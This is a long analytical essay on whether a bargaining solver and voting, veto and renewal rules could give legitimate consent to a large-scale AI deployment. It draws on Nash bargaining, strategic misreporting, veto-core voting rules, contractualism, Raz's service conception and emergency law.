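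A bargaining formula can give people a smaller share because their wishes are modest. When A and B divide the unit of electricity from the earlier example, the Nash solution gives them half each if both value every part of it equally. Now suppose B grew up with power cuts, learned to live on very little, and reports having no use for more than a quarter. Once B has a quarter, a larger share would lower A's utility without raising B's, so the Nash solution gives A the other three quarters. B would be satisfied with the result, and the estimate of B's present wishes would be correct.

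If the designers gave B half anyway, they would replace B's wishes with their own view of what B ought to want. Conversation is a better way, because an elicitor can explain what people do with a reliable supply and then ask again. This may free B from low expectations, or it may talk B into wanting what the elicitor's designers value. Nobody has a clean test that tells these apart. Checking whether B's new wishes last would not be enough, because the slanted conversations about social media also had effects that lasted for weeks. It would be more convincing if B kept the new view after discussing it with neighbours who had not spoken to the elicitor.

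### Why it can pay to lie

Even when people know their preferences, they have reasons to misreport them. In the running example, policies P, Q and R are worth 12, 6 and 0 to A, and 0, 4 and 5 to B. With a fallback of zero for both, the Nash solution selects Q. Suppose A claims that Q is worth only 3. For a lottery that selects P with probability t and Q otherwise, the solver now maximises (3 + 9t) × (4 − 4t), which is largest when t is 1/3. This lottery lowers B's expected utility from 4 to 2.67 and raises A's true expected utility from 6 to 8, the same gain A made earlier from being able to go ahead alone.

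A can exaggerate too much. A lottery with a 20 per cent chance of P and an 80 per cent chance of R is worth 2.4 to A and 4 to B. If A claims that Q is worth less than 2.4, the solver will calculate that some lottery between P and R is better than Q for both parties and drop Q. The Nash solution is then a coin toss between P and R, which is worth only 6 to A. A party that can predict what the others will report can exaggerate almost to this limit without crossing it, so better models of people's preferences would also help those who want to lie.

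Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, considered parties whose ranking of outcomes is public but whose attitude to risk is private. Since the Nash solution tends to give a cautious party a smaller share, each party does best by claiming to be as willing to take risks as the rules allow, whatever the others report. In the earlier division of electricity, B's utility was the square root of its share, and it got a third. If B claims to value every unit equally, it gets half.

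In that case the lie makes the result fairer, and Crawford and Varian found that equal division is the general outcome for a single good. But this depends on a rule that nobody may claim to enjoy risk. If the parties can report any power of their share as their utility, so that A claims xᵃ and B claims (1 − x)ᵇ, the Nash solution gives A a share of a/(a + b). When B reports a power of 1, A can get two thirds by reporting 2 and nine tenths by reporting 9. Each party can therefore always gain by reporting a higher power.

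With several goods, the parties can also misreport which ones they want, and no single lie is best in every situation. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed this case for a class of rules that includes the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions. When both parties report utilities that rise linearly with each good, the stable outcomes are roughly those of a market in which everyone starts with an equal share and then trades. This holds under either solution, so stakeholders could make the choice between them irrelevant by lying. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, adds that manipulation can lead to outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal under the parties' true preferences.

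Verified software does not help with any of this. A proof can establish that the solver found the Nash solution for the utilities it received, but not that A told the truth about Q. Ammann makes the general point in her 2026 thesis that as computers check more of the reasoning, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions they start from, and she wants tools that help people audit these. An auditor could compare A's claims with its past choices, but those choices are ambiguous, and A would know about the audit.

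A procedure that uses less information prevents some lies but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. The procedure that Gupta and colleagues propose takes no utilities, so parties can't exaggerate them, but a party can still gain influence by exaggerating how far the result is from its favourite option. Suppose two parties are choosing a point on a line from 0 to 1, and their favourites are 0.25 and 1. The procedure settles halfway between them, at 0.625. If the first party pretends that its favourite is 0, the result moves to 0.5, which is closer to its true favourite.

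### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even honest reports can mislead a solver when people have different beliefs. Mongin imagines a poor country that is considering a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some of its people expect the bridge to bring so much trade that it will end their old way of life, and they welcome that. The others love the old way of life and expect only a little extra convenience. Everybody wants the bridge, but at least one group is wrong about what it will do. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge. *Philippe Mongin*, a memorial article about him, gives the starker example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

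A solver could make this mistake in the following case. Suppose a new canal would give A a gain of 1 if the climate becomes wetter and a loss of 1.5 if it does not, with the payoffs reversed for B. A thinks a wetter climate is 80 per cent likely, so A expects to gain 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.5. B thinks it is only 20 per cent likely and also expects to gain 0.5. If the solver uses each party's own beliefs and a fallback of zero, it will choose to build the canal.

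If A and B shared a single estimate, p, of the chance of a wetter climate, A would expect 2.5p − 1.5, which is a gain only if p is above 0.6. B would expect 1 − 2.5p, which is a gain only if p is below 0.4. No value of p gives both an expected gain, and in either climate one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 1.5.

Bets like this are common, and often there is nothing wrong with them. If two friends disagree about a horse and bet money on it, the loser has no complaint because he chose to bet. But a solver that builds the canal has placed the bet on behalf of A and B, and the loser could fairly object to that.

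Dalrymple's design lets stakeholders record disagreements about the world model, so the problem could easily arise. The solver could instead use one shared model. If that model put the chance of a wetter climate at 50 per cent, each party would expect to lose 0.25, and the solver would reject the canal. That seems wiser, but A and B both want the canal, so the solver would be replacing their actual preferences with those they would have if they believed the modellers.

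Mongin considers a compromise in which unanimity counts only if people also agree about the probabilities and about how good each outcome is. But he shows that even an agreed probability can be wrong. For example, two people each draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in a hundred is white and the rest are black, look at it in private and put it back. Someone then asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is odd or even. A person who drew a white ball will be 99 per cent sure that the other drew a black one, and so that the total is odd. If both answer "odd" with that much confidence, both must have drawn white balls, so the total is two, which is even.

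Elicitors who interview stakeholders separately could make the same mistake on a larger scale, by averaging beliefs that people would have revised after hearing one another's evidence. In Mongin's example, the two people correct themselves as soon as they hear each other's answers. The supporters of the bridge might do the same if they met, but they would then probably stop agreeing about it.

### Scoring by the worst case

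Dalrymple proposes using a set of models, which avoids choosing a single probability. But if the solver scores policies by their worst case, the result depends on which quantity's worst case it uses.

Suppose a stakeholder values a policy at 5 in each of two models. The stakeholder values the status quo at 3 in the first, where an AI race ends badly, and at 8 in the second, where it does not.

| | First model | Second model | Worst case |
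|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Status quo | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Gain from the policy | +2 | −3 | −3 |

If the solver compares the worst case of the policy with the worst case of the status quo, it prefers the policy, which scores 5 against 3. But in the second model, she would lose 3 by accepting the policy. A solver that first calculated the gain within each model would find a worst case of −3 and reject the policy. The first method can record a gain for someone who will be worse off because it compares the policy in one future with the status quo in another.

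Scoring the gains instead favours whatever the designers treat as the default. If the policy were already in place, a proposal to return to the status quo would have a worst case of −2, and the solver would reject that too. Neither method determines what the stakeholder should do, because the models disagree and the design assigns them no probabilities. Even with the same utilities for every outcome, a cautious person who fears the race might accept the policy and a hopeful one might refuse it.

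In a footnote to his 2022 post, Dalrymple adopts a version of the second method for part of the plan. For an initial period, while the system builds infrastructure around the world, he would score it only on how its own actions affect the safety conditions. This makes sense for safety, because the system should not be penalized for disasters it did not cause. In a bargain, the same baseline would also partly determine who appears to have gained.

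### What a perfect estimate would still lack

Premise 5 is false for every method anyone has tested on ordinary people. It could be nearly true for a few governments with expert negotiators, if they had time to question the elicitors and a reason to be honest. The accuracy needed depends on the policies being compared. Even a large error does no harm if one policy is far better for everyone, but the choice between G and H is close enough for a small error to decide it.

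But even if the solver had everyone's exact preferences, those preferences would not amount to a choice. Mongin gives the example of a candidate who wins every vote, although some voters preferred someone else and supported her for strategic reasons. He thinks her election would be legitimate because the people chose her. The solver might instead identify a policy that everyone prefers but nobody has chosen.

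The woman by the river might prefer H for herself and still vote against it, because it does nothing for the people on the opposite bank or because she has promised to vote with her brother. A better elicitor would have found out about both reasons, and a good enough model could predict her decision as well as her preferences. But even a correct forecast that she will say yes does not commit her to anything.

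## Adding real approval: votes, vetoes and the right to withdraw

The simplest answer to these doubts is that the bargaining solver only proposes a policy, which stakeholders can accept or reject in the review that follows. Someone who votes yes has agreed to the policy, even if the elicitors estimated her preferences badly, so the difficulty is with those who vote no.

### What the vote adds

Voters in Dalrymple's review process get one report on the policy and another on the world without it. The second report is useful because voters might otherwise reject a policy for a risk that would be greater without it. But both reports draw on the world model that the solver used. If the modellers exaggerated the danger of an AI race, the solver started from a fallback that was too bleak, and the voters then read a forecast with the same mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that referendums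 and public consultations reach many people but in less depth. AI could help voters understand a complicated policy, but the Endowment warns of biased summaries and of people losing trust in opaque AI processes.

Stakeholders also have only one policy to accept or reject. In 1978 the economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed how much power this gives to whoever writes the proposal. Suppose a school board wants the largest budget it can get, while the typical voter wants $5 million. If a "no" vote would leave the schools with $4 million, she will accept anything up to $6 million, because that is no further from her ideal than $4 million is. If a "no" vote would leave them with $1 million, she will accept up to $9 million.

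A bleak fallback has the same effect on a vote about AI. Policy P gives A 12 and B nothing, and the Nash solution selects it when the alternative is a catastrophe in which they each lose 100. If A and B then vote, both will approve P, although B would prefer either Q or R. As with the ship's master who agreed to pay £1,000 for a tow, B's acceptance does little to justify the terms. The organisers could reduce the problem by showing voters what other formulas would have selected and letting them send the proposal back with amendments.

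A weighted majority would also bind everyone who voted against the policy. Dalrymple would let such a majority replace majority voting with another method. This mainly helps whoever already has the votes, because they could adopt a method that makes their later proposals easier to pass. A minority that wanted a veto would have to persuade the majority to grant one.

### The price of unanimity

If every stakeholder had to approve, no decision would bind a dissenter. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock took unanimity as their standard in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), then asked why sensible people might settle for less. They weighed what a person expects to lose from decisions that others make against her will against the time and effort of reaching a decision. The expected loss falls as a decision requires more votes, and reaches zero at unanimity. The time and effort rise with the number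 of people who have to agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

Suppose a decision requires a share x of the votes, the expected loss from other people's decisions is 60(1 − x)², and the loss from the effort of deciding is 20x². The total loss is 20 whether the rule requires half the votes or all of them, and it is lowest, at 15, when the rule requires three quarters. If a replaces 60 and b replaces 20, the share that minimizes the total loss is a/(a + b).

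| Situation | a | b | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| Danger triples the cost of deciding | 60 | 60 | 50% |
| Losing a vote costs three times as much | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| AI cuts the cost of deciding to a quarter | 60 | 5 | 92% |

The deployment Dalrymple describes would be both urgent and far-reaching, so the second and third rows conflict. One way to satisfy both would be to let a simple majority approve a short emergency deployment and require much broader support for a long one.

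Unanimity is hard to reach partly because every party can demand payment for its vote. Suppose a policy would benefit ten countries by 10 each. If one country demands 50 to approve it, the other nine can pay about 5.6 each and still gain. If two countries demand 50 each, the other eight would have to pay 12.5 each, which is more than the policy is worth to them, so they refuse and no country gets the benefit.

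A veto also protects whichever default is in place. The philosopher Brian Barry imagined five people in a railway carriage with no sign about smoking. One smoker can fill the carriage with smoke if smoking is allowed until all five agree to ban it, and one non-smoker can prevent smoking if it is forbidden until all five agree to allow it. When laboratories are already racing, a rule that requires everyone's approval for a deployment would let one laboratory block it and keep exposing everyone else to a danger they never accepted either.

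Buchanan and Tullock thought people could unanimously adopt a rule that lets later decisions pass without unanimity, because nobody knows how often they will be on the losing side. As with a bargaining rule, it would bind the losers of later votes only if people had actually adopted it.

### A veto in proportion to size

A voting rule between majority rule and unanimity could make a group's power to block an option depend on the group's size and how low its members rank the option. Dong and colleagues developed rules of this kind as part of ARIA's project on aggregating safety preferences. Their rules use people's utilities and the lines they draw between acceptable and unacceptable options to determine which options society may adopt.

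Dong and colleagues give three reasons to block an option: too few people accept it, it burdens a minority disproportionately, or another option is decisively better. A threshold rule addresses the first by permitting every option that at least a fixed share of people, such as half, accept. They prove that threshold rules are the only ones that judge each option separately, treat all people alike and all options alike, and never block an option because one more person accepts it. But a threshold rule cannot distinguish a few scattered, mild objections from those of a minority whose members all rank the option near the bottom.

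The Disapproval Veto Core is designed to protect such minorities. It builds on a principle from the economist Hervé Moulin, that a group should be able to block a share of the options equal to its share of the voters. A group can block an option if it meets two conditions:

- every member finds the option unacceptable;
- the share of all options that every member prefers to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters.

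Suppose ten people are choosing among ten flood-control policies, one of which would put a reservoir in a valley where three of them live. The other seven find the reservoir acceptable, so a threshold of one half permits it. The three residents make up 0.3 of the voters, so to block it they must all prefer the same eight or more policies to it (more than 0.7 of the ten). If they do, and all three find the reservoir unacceptable, they can block it whatever the others think. If one of them decides she could live with the reservoir, the other two can block it only if both rank it last.

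Dong and colleagues also describe the rule as a budget. Each of the ten voters has enough budget to remove slightly less than one policy, so the three residents together can remove slightly less than three. They can therefore remove two whole policies, and the reservoir has to be one of the two they would remove.

The Disapproval Veto Core always permits at least one option, even if nobody accepts any of them. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core corrects this by giving objectors more power when an option has few supporters. It divides the size of the objecting group by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by the number of voters. Seven people accept the reservoir, so the three residents can block it if they all prefer more than 1 − 3/7, or 57 per cent, of the policies to it. Six policies are enough. The table shows how many policies a group of objectors must all prefer to the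 one they want to block when everyone else accepts it.

| Objectors out of ten | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot block | 9 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 |

Under the approval-weighted rule, an option that fewer than half accept never passes, while small minorities get only slightly more power than under the original rule. Dong and colleagues also considered doubling everyone's budget, which gives the same guarantee about majorities but doubles the power of every small group. Doubling budgets can also, oddly, make a blocked option permissible when another person who rejects it joins the vote.

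Both kinds of veto depend on which other policies are on the list. Suppose the organisers add two policies that would flood the valley more deeply. The residents still prefer eight policies to the reservoir, but eight out of twelve is only 67 per cent, so under the Disapproval Veto Core they can no longer block the reservoir. Four such additions would remove their veto under the approval-weighted rule. Whoever sets the agenda could therefore weaken a minority's veto by adding proposals that nobody intends to adopt. A threshold rule does not have this weakness, because adding policies does not change whether the reservoir meets the threshold.

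For the third reason, Dong and colleagues compare the options in pairs. If everyone accepts some option, this method blocks every option that anybody rejects. Applying it after the approval-weighted rule gives a combined rule that satisfies all three principles.

### Five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on data from five sources. In 319 elections from the CoVal dataset, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could flag any they found unacceptable. Another 600 elections were synthetic, and nine came from surveys and experiments around real political elections. For the kidney data, the researchers compared imaginary patients using 301 people's views on what should matter in allocating kidneys. The Moral Machine data came from an online experiment on how self-driving cars should behave in accidents. The table counts the elections in which each rule permitted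 at least one option with the fault described.

| Dataset | Elections | Majority threshold: a minority could block the option | Disapproval Veto Core: fewer than half accept the option | Approval-Weighted Veto Core: either fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | 50 | 52 | 0 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 115 | 347 | 0 |
| Political | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Kidney | 60 | 37 | 60 | 0 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

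The zeros in the last column follow from the definition of the approval-weighted rule. The experiments are more useful for showing how often the simpler rules fail. In the median political election, only 4 per cent of people accepted the least popular option that the Disapproval Veto Core permitted. The figure was 8 per cent in the median kidney election.

The approval-weighted rule did worse on the third principle. In 175 of the CoVal elections, there was an answer that everybody accepted, but in 132 of these the rule also permitted an answer that somebody rejected. The combined rule never did this. But on the kidney data it left little more than one option out of a hundred, so it nearly determined the outcome.

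These data contain much less consent than the paper's title might suggest. The CoVal participants did not have to flag anything, and Dong and colleagues counted every unflagged answer as acceptable, which treats silence as approval. In the kidney data, they used a formula to set the line between acceptable and unacceptable patients. In the Moral Machine data, they treated each of 137 countries as a single voter and calculated which policies it would accept. The experiments show how the rules behave with varied and partly realistic preferences, but they cannot show that anyone would accept a rule's result on something that mattered to them.

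Dong and colleagues assume that the legitimacy of the permitted options rests on how well they represent and respect "the input of those it affects". That is a reasonable standard for a voting rule, but it makes legitimacy depend on how the rule treats people's answers. If the residents of the valley agree on only seven better policies, the reservoir may receive what the paper calls societal consent even though all three have refused it. Dong and colleagues say readers may replace "consent" with "approval" without misunderstanding the paper.

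They also assume that people tell the truth. A voter who finds one option acceptable but prefers another may gain by calling the first unacceptable. Three people who want to block an option can agree in advance on which eight to rank above it. If many people voted in these ways, the approval-weighted rule might permit nothing.

### When nothing is acceptable

A bargaining solution returns a policy whenever there is one that everyone prefers to the fallback. Suppose A will accept only policies worth at least 7 to A, and B only those worth at least 4.5 to B. With a fallback of zero, the Nash solution still selects Q, which is worth 6 to A and 4 to B, so both would reject it. If the rule required both to accept, none of P, Q, R or any lottery over them would pass. The organisers would then know that they had no agreement, which they could not tell from the solver's answer.

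*Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026), another paper from the ARIA project, gives the example of a company with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1 per cent of risky requests but refuses 15 per cent of harmless ones. The permissive version's rates are 0.9 and 3 per cent. A safety team will accept at most 0.5 per cent harmful replies, and a customer at most 10 per cent refusals. The company can satisfy both by sending 55 per cent of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one, which gives rates of 0.46 and 9.6 per cent.

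Now a regulator limits harmful replies to 0.3 per cent. Meeting that limit would mean sending at least 75 per cent of conversations to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows no more than about 58 per cent, so no mixture satisfies everybody. Teh and Goldberg point out that the current system is one of the options too, so keeping it is still a choice. Similarly, if stakeholders reject Dalrymple's policy, they get whatever happens without it, including any AI race.

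Teh and Goldberg would choose the mixture that comes closest to satisfying everyone. They measure each party's violation as the distance from the mixture to the nearest point on the boundary of what that party would accept, because a yes or no doesn't show how much someone minds. The company can minimise the average violation or give more weight to the largest. In one synthetic test, giving all the weight to the largest violation reduced it from 0.391 to 0.225 but raised the average from 0.047 to 0.066. They add that safety requirements without exceptions should limit the options from the start rather than be part of the compromise.

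Under fairly mild conditions, their method needs answers from only a random sample of people, and the number of questions needed for a given accuracy does not depend on population size. This makes it practical for finding a good compromise among billions of people. But nobody outside the sample has approved anything. In the chatbot example, the company would also override at least one party whichever mixture it chose.

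### Ending a deployment

Even unanimous approval would cover only the start of a long deployment, because consent to something ongoing usually includes the power to stop it. In the 2022 post, the founding coalition sets the policy's time limit by weighing the harm of lock-in against how long researchers need to solve a more ambitious form of alignment. Both considerations are sensible, but neither is about whether people still want the system.

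Renewal votes would let people withdraw their approval of a policy, but how well this works depends heavily on what happens if a vote fails. Suppose either side needs two thirds of the votes to get its way. If the policy lapses unless people renew it, it needs 67 per cent support to continue. If it continues unless people cancel it, it can survive with only 34 per cent. The first rule is much closer to consent, because the people who want to continue have to win others over.

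A renewal clause may not last, either. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it for a limited time or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, which ended the need for further renewal. Voters could make an AI policy permanent in the same way unless its founders prevented one generation from giving up the next generation's vote.

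The alternative to renewal can also get worse while the system is running. Suppose a policy is worth 4 to B, who would have 3 without it. Over ten years B closes its own power stations because the AI system supplies cheaper electricity, so losing the system would now leave B at −5. B would vote to renew even if the policy's value had dropped to 0. To keep the vote meaningful, the organisers would have to pay for reserve capacity they hoped never to use.

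Switching the system off also does not remove what it has built. If voters ended Dalrymple's policy after ten years, somebody would still have to run or dismantle its infrastructure around the world. A flooded valley can be drained, but its former residents may have settled elsewhere, and nobody can make a published secret private again. Designers could make reversibility one of the conditions a policy must provably meet, for instance by requiring that every country be able to restore its earlier electricity supply within six months. They could then ask for broader support for policies that make permanent changes, since Buchanan and Tullock's first cost is higher when the losers of a vote cannot hope to reverse the result.

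A renewal vote lets a majority end the policy for everyone, but someone who loses that vote is in the same position as someone who lost the first one, unless she can leave by herself. She could easily opt out of some services, such as an AI-run clinic or water supply, but not out of a worldwide ban on building catastrophic AI without weakening it for everybody else. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, allows a state to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The part of Dalrymple's plan meant to end the period of acute risk is therefore the hardest to combine with an individual right to withdraw.

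### Helping people to negotiate

A more radical change would be to use AI to help parties make agreements themselves. In *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a 2026 post written with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, Ammann imagines coalitions that form through many such agreements rather than through "a single decisive move". She argues that deals which would benefit everyone often fail because it takes so much effort to find out what is true, work out what one wants, bargain over terms, and check that the others keep their word. AI could reduce that effort.

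Suppose a factory gains 10 by polluting a river, and each of 15 villagers downstream loses 1. The villagers could pay the factory 12 to stop, which would leave the two sides better off by a combined 5. But if negotiating takes each villager time and trouble worth 0.5, the total of 7.5 exceeds that gain, and they don't attempt it. If AI advocates reduce the burden to 0.05 each, the total falls to 0.75 and the deal becomes worthwhile. Unlike a policy from the solver, the deal would bind the factory and the villagers because they had made it. On Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning, making negotiation take less effort also makes it easier to require everyone's agreement.

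The factory, the villagers and the water company could also each keep a model of what they know best, without needing a single model of the whole world. They could exchange forecasts and compare them with what happened. That would make them less dependent on one set of reports than the voters in Dalrymple's review are.

However, real agreements depend on what people have when they start. In the example, the villagers pay the factory because it is already free to pollute. If they had a right to clean water, the factory would have to pay them at least 15 to give it up. That is more than it gains from polluting, so it would have to stop and would receive nothing. Ammann accepts that the rich tend to gain more from trade, but suggests that this may be tolerable if everyone is getting richer quickly. If Alice starts with 2 units and Bob with 1, and both double every year, Bob always has what Alice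 had a year earlier. This is reassuring about food and medicine, but less so about things that people compete for, like land by the sea, because Alice can outbid Bob every year. Someone who starts with nothing would still have nothing, however many times it doubled.

Ammann's account also depends on having time to negotiate. She expects AI progress to remain gradual for at least several years, with no single party able to dominate the others, and admits that her story may not help much if a very fast takeoff happens soon. Even with enough time, a laboratory that would rather race than negotiate can refuse every offer. She proposes making society harder to attack and cooperation more rewarding, so that fewer parties want to refuse.

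Whether an AI advocate's agreement binds the person it represents depends on what she has authorised. If she tells it to accept any electricity contract below a certain price, she has consented to the contract it finds, much as she would through a human agent. An advocate that only predicts what she would accept is no better than the solver. *Habermolt* (2026), which describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate for people, distinguishes AI that mediates between people who are present from AI that represents people who are absent. Representatives can take part in far more discussions, but they may not represent people faithfully. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports earlier research in which AI agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the underlying model's own leanings as they debated. If both sides in a negotiation used the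 same model, their advocates might agree because they had drifted towards each other.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, therefore want AI to lower the barriers to discussion without replacing human choice with machine judgement. Discussion could also come before a vote. Dong and colleagues see their work as complementary to proposals for consent assemblies, in which people first try to reach agreement by talking, and suggest that their voting rules could help if disagreement persists.

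ARIA has also funded work on deliberation, through Aviv Ovadya's project at the AI & Democracy Foundation. The foundation's *Adoption* page describes the project in one sentence, as designing and coordinating deliberative processes to define formal safety specifications for advanced AI systems, and lists no completed process or specification. Ovadya is also the contact for *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which presents a framework for judging how democratic a decision process is. In *Why focus on deliberative processes?*, the foundation acknowledges that the promise of deliberation "outpaces current practice", and it is mapping the tools and research that are still missing.

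## What could justify deployment if consent is missing

People sometimes act rightly towards others without their consent. A firefighter may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading, and a court may punish a thief who never accepted its authority. Defenders of an AI deployment that some stakeholders rejected, or never heard of, could similarly argue that nobody has a reasonable complaint about it, that people do better under it, that everyone had an equal say, or that an emergency made it necessary. The computed bargain might support these arguments even if it isn't a form of consent.

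### Reasonable complaints

Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, starts from the idea that we should be able to justify our conduct to one another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, he considers an act wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Because the test is what people *could* reasonably reject, whether or not they do, it covers people who were never asked, and a refusal counts against a policy only if it has a good enough reason behind it.

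*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns the test into formal logic for household robots and lists three requirements for a reason to reject a principle. The reason must concern how the principle affects people, it must belong to one person rather than add up many people's losses, and anyone else in the same position must be able to give it. A person also has to compare her complaint with other people's, and she can't reasonably reject a policy if every alternative would burden someone else more than the policy burdens her.

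Someone can miss out on a small gain in utility without having a reasonable complaint. Suppose a man owns the only well in a dry valley and charges his neighbour heavily for water. One policy would supply free water, which is worth 0.1 to him and 10 to her. Another would protect part of his business and is worth 0.2 to him and 5.1 to her. If both get zero without an agreement, the Nash solution is a lottery with a 52 per cent chance of the second policy, which cuts her expected gain from 10 to 7.45. Because his gain is so small, an extra 0.1 doubles it and has a large effect on the product of their gains. But he objects to free water because he could no longer overcharge her, and she has no reason to accept a principle that protects his power to do so.

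Someone can also have a strong complaint about a policy that serves her well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a principle that assigns burdens by race with one that assigns the same burdens at random. A person who bears a burden because of her race can object that the principle fails to respect her, even though the burden is no heavier. Here too, utilities alone don't distinguish the two cases.

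In *Negotiative Alignment*, Mushkani, Berard and Koseki (2025) found a similar problem when Montreal residents rated streets from 1 to 4. Wheelchair users gave one site a 1 for accessibility because kerbs often blocked their way. LGBTQIA2+ participants gave another street a 1 for aesthetics because they doubted that it was safe or that they were welcome there. Only twelve people took part, which is too few to draw conclusions about Montreal, but their ratings show that the same score can stand for complaints that need different remedies.

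Scanlon's test has trouble when many people each have a smaller complaint. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a woman called Blue and many other people will all die at 30 without treatment. One treatment would let Blue live to 70 and do nothing for the others, while another would let everyone live to 35. If we compare complaints one at a time, Blue's is the strongest, because she would lose 35 years under the second treatment and each of the others would lose only 5 under the first. The test would favor her even over a million people, which Parfit thinks is clearly wrong.

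A bargain does better here. If each year of life counts equally and there are N other people, the Nash solution treats Blue alone with probability (7 − N)/(7N + 7), which is 3/7 for one other person and zero for seven or more. The solver could also search for the person who would lose most under each policy and check whether another policy would reduce that loss. But somebody would still have to judge which losses are reasonable grounds for complaint, and the justification would rest on that judgement.

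### Doing better by obeying

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that authority must help people act on reasons they already have. Kirby (2017) sets out three conditions in *The Service Conception*.

Suppose an AI system sets daily catch limits on a lake. Each fisherman has reason to keep the fish stock alive but can't count the fish himself. The normal justification thesis requires that he would act on his reasons better by following the limit than by using his own judgement. The independence condition requires that getting the decision right matter more than making it oneself. A catch limit meets this condition, but an order about whom to marry would not, however good the match. The dependence thesis requires the system to base the limit on the fishermen's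 own reasons, not on, for example, a hotel's wish for a quiet lake. If all three hold, the limit replaces the fisherman's judgement about how much to catch.

Consent plays only a small part in this theory. Kirby explains that, for Raz, consent can decide marginal cases but usually can't justify an authority that fails the other tests. The theory therefore looks promising as a justification for deployment without consent, provided the system's judgment really is better than people's own.

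But suppose the system closes the lake with a steel net instead of setting a limit. This gives the fisherman no instruction that he could do better or worse by obeying. Raz's theory is about commands, and much of what Dalrymple's system would do, such as building infrastructure, involves none. Defenders could extend the theory to let a system act on people whenever this serves their reasons better than leaving them alone, but the same argument would let a surgeon operate on an unwilling patient whenever the operation was wise.

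Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, define power as the ability to make unilateral decisions that affect other people's interests, a definition broad enough to include the net. They argue that accuracy, expertise and efficiency don't show who is entitled to such power. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that American judges used to estimate risk when deciding whether to detain people before trial. It gave the company that built it influence over decisions that had belonged to the state. More accurate scores would have led to better decisions, but would not have justified the company's influence over them. Modellers who estimate a stakeholder's fallback would have similar influence.

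Even when the system gives instructions, people need some way to tell whether they should follow them. Raz writes that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", though Kirby finds that other parts of Raz's work seem to drop this requirement. The fisherman could look up what happened to the fish stock under earlier catch limits, but nobody has a comparable record for policies meant to prevent an AI catastrophe that has never occurred.

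The bargain could help meet the dependence thesis, since it starts from what the stakeholders say they want. But Raz thinks people's reasons are facts, which they can be wrong about. A fisherman who believes the lake can't run out of fish will say he wants no limit, although he has good reason to want one. The normal justification thesis also requires the bargain to help each fisherman act on his own reasons, and a bargain between the fishermen and the hotel might be a fair compromise without doing that.

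### Cancelling the election because the polls are good

Many people think a democratic decision has authority partly because everyone had an equal say in it. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the quality of the results can't fully explain this authority. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* likewise concludes that the normal justification thesis fails to capture when a democratic authority is legitimate.

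Suppose a polling company has predicted every election correctly for forty years. To save money, the government cancels the next election and gives office to the candidate the company expects to win. She would have won, but the voters have still lost something. In an election, they can change their minds until they vote, and the result changes with them. Without one, a voter who changes her mind late can only hope the company notices. The new leader also owes her position to a company that could have named someone else, and her opponents have no ballots to recount.

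Voters together control an election, even though one vote among ten million almost never changes the result. A sceptic could object that each voter therefore loses almost nothing if a forecast replaces the election. If equality is what matters, the sceptic could add, drawing the winner's name from a hat or using a solver that gives each person the same weight would also treat everyone equally. But with a draw or a forecast, voters are equal only because none of them has any control, and whoever runs the forecast has more than they do. An equal say means sharing control on equal terms, which requires people to take part.

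Stone and Mittelstadt are cautiously optimistic about democratic authorisation as a way to legitimise automated decisions. They think consent often fails because the systems are opaque and people can't avoid them. A vote could therefore justify a deployment that not everyone accepts, as long as the people it affects have a fair share of the votes. The organisers could use the bargaining solver to find proposals worth voting on, much as parties use polls to drop unpopular policies before election day.

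### Necessity and its limits

Necessity is the most natural defence of a plan to end a dangerous period. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a Minnesota case decided in 1910, a steamship's crew kept it tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the waves drove it against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The emergency excused the crew from getting permission, and the court agreed that they had acted prudently. But the court still made the ship's owner pay, because the crew had saved his ship at somebody else's expense.

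Governments claim much wider powers in emergencies, and the law usually limits those powers. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights lets states suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the emergency strictly requires, and they may never suspend the ban on torture. South Africa's constitution allows a state of emergency to last 21 days, after which the National Assembly may extend it by up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of members, and later ones need 60 per cent. Courts may rule on whether the emergency is valid. A thirty-year AI deployment under these rules would need about 120 extensions.

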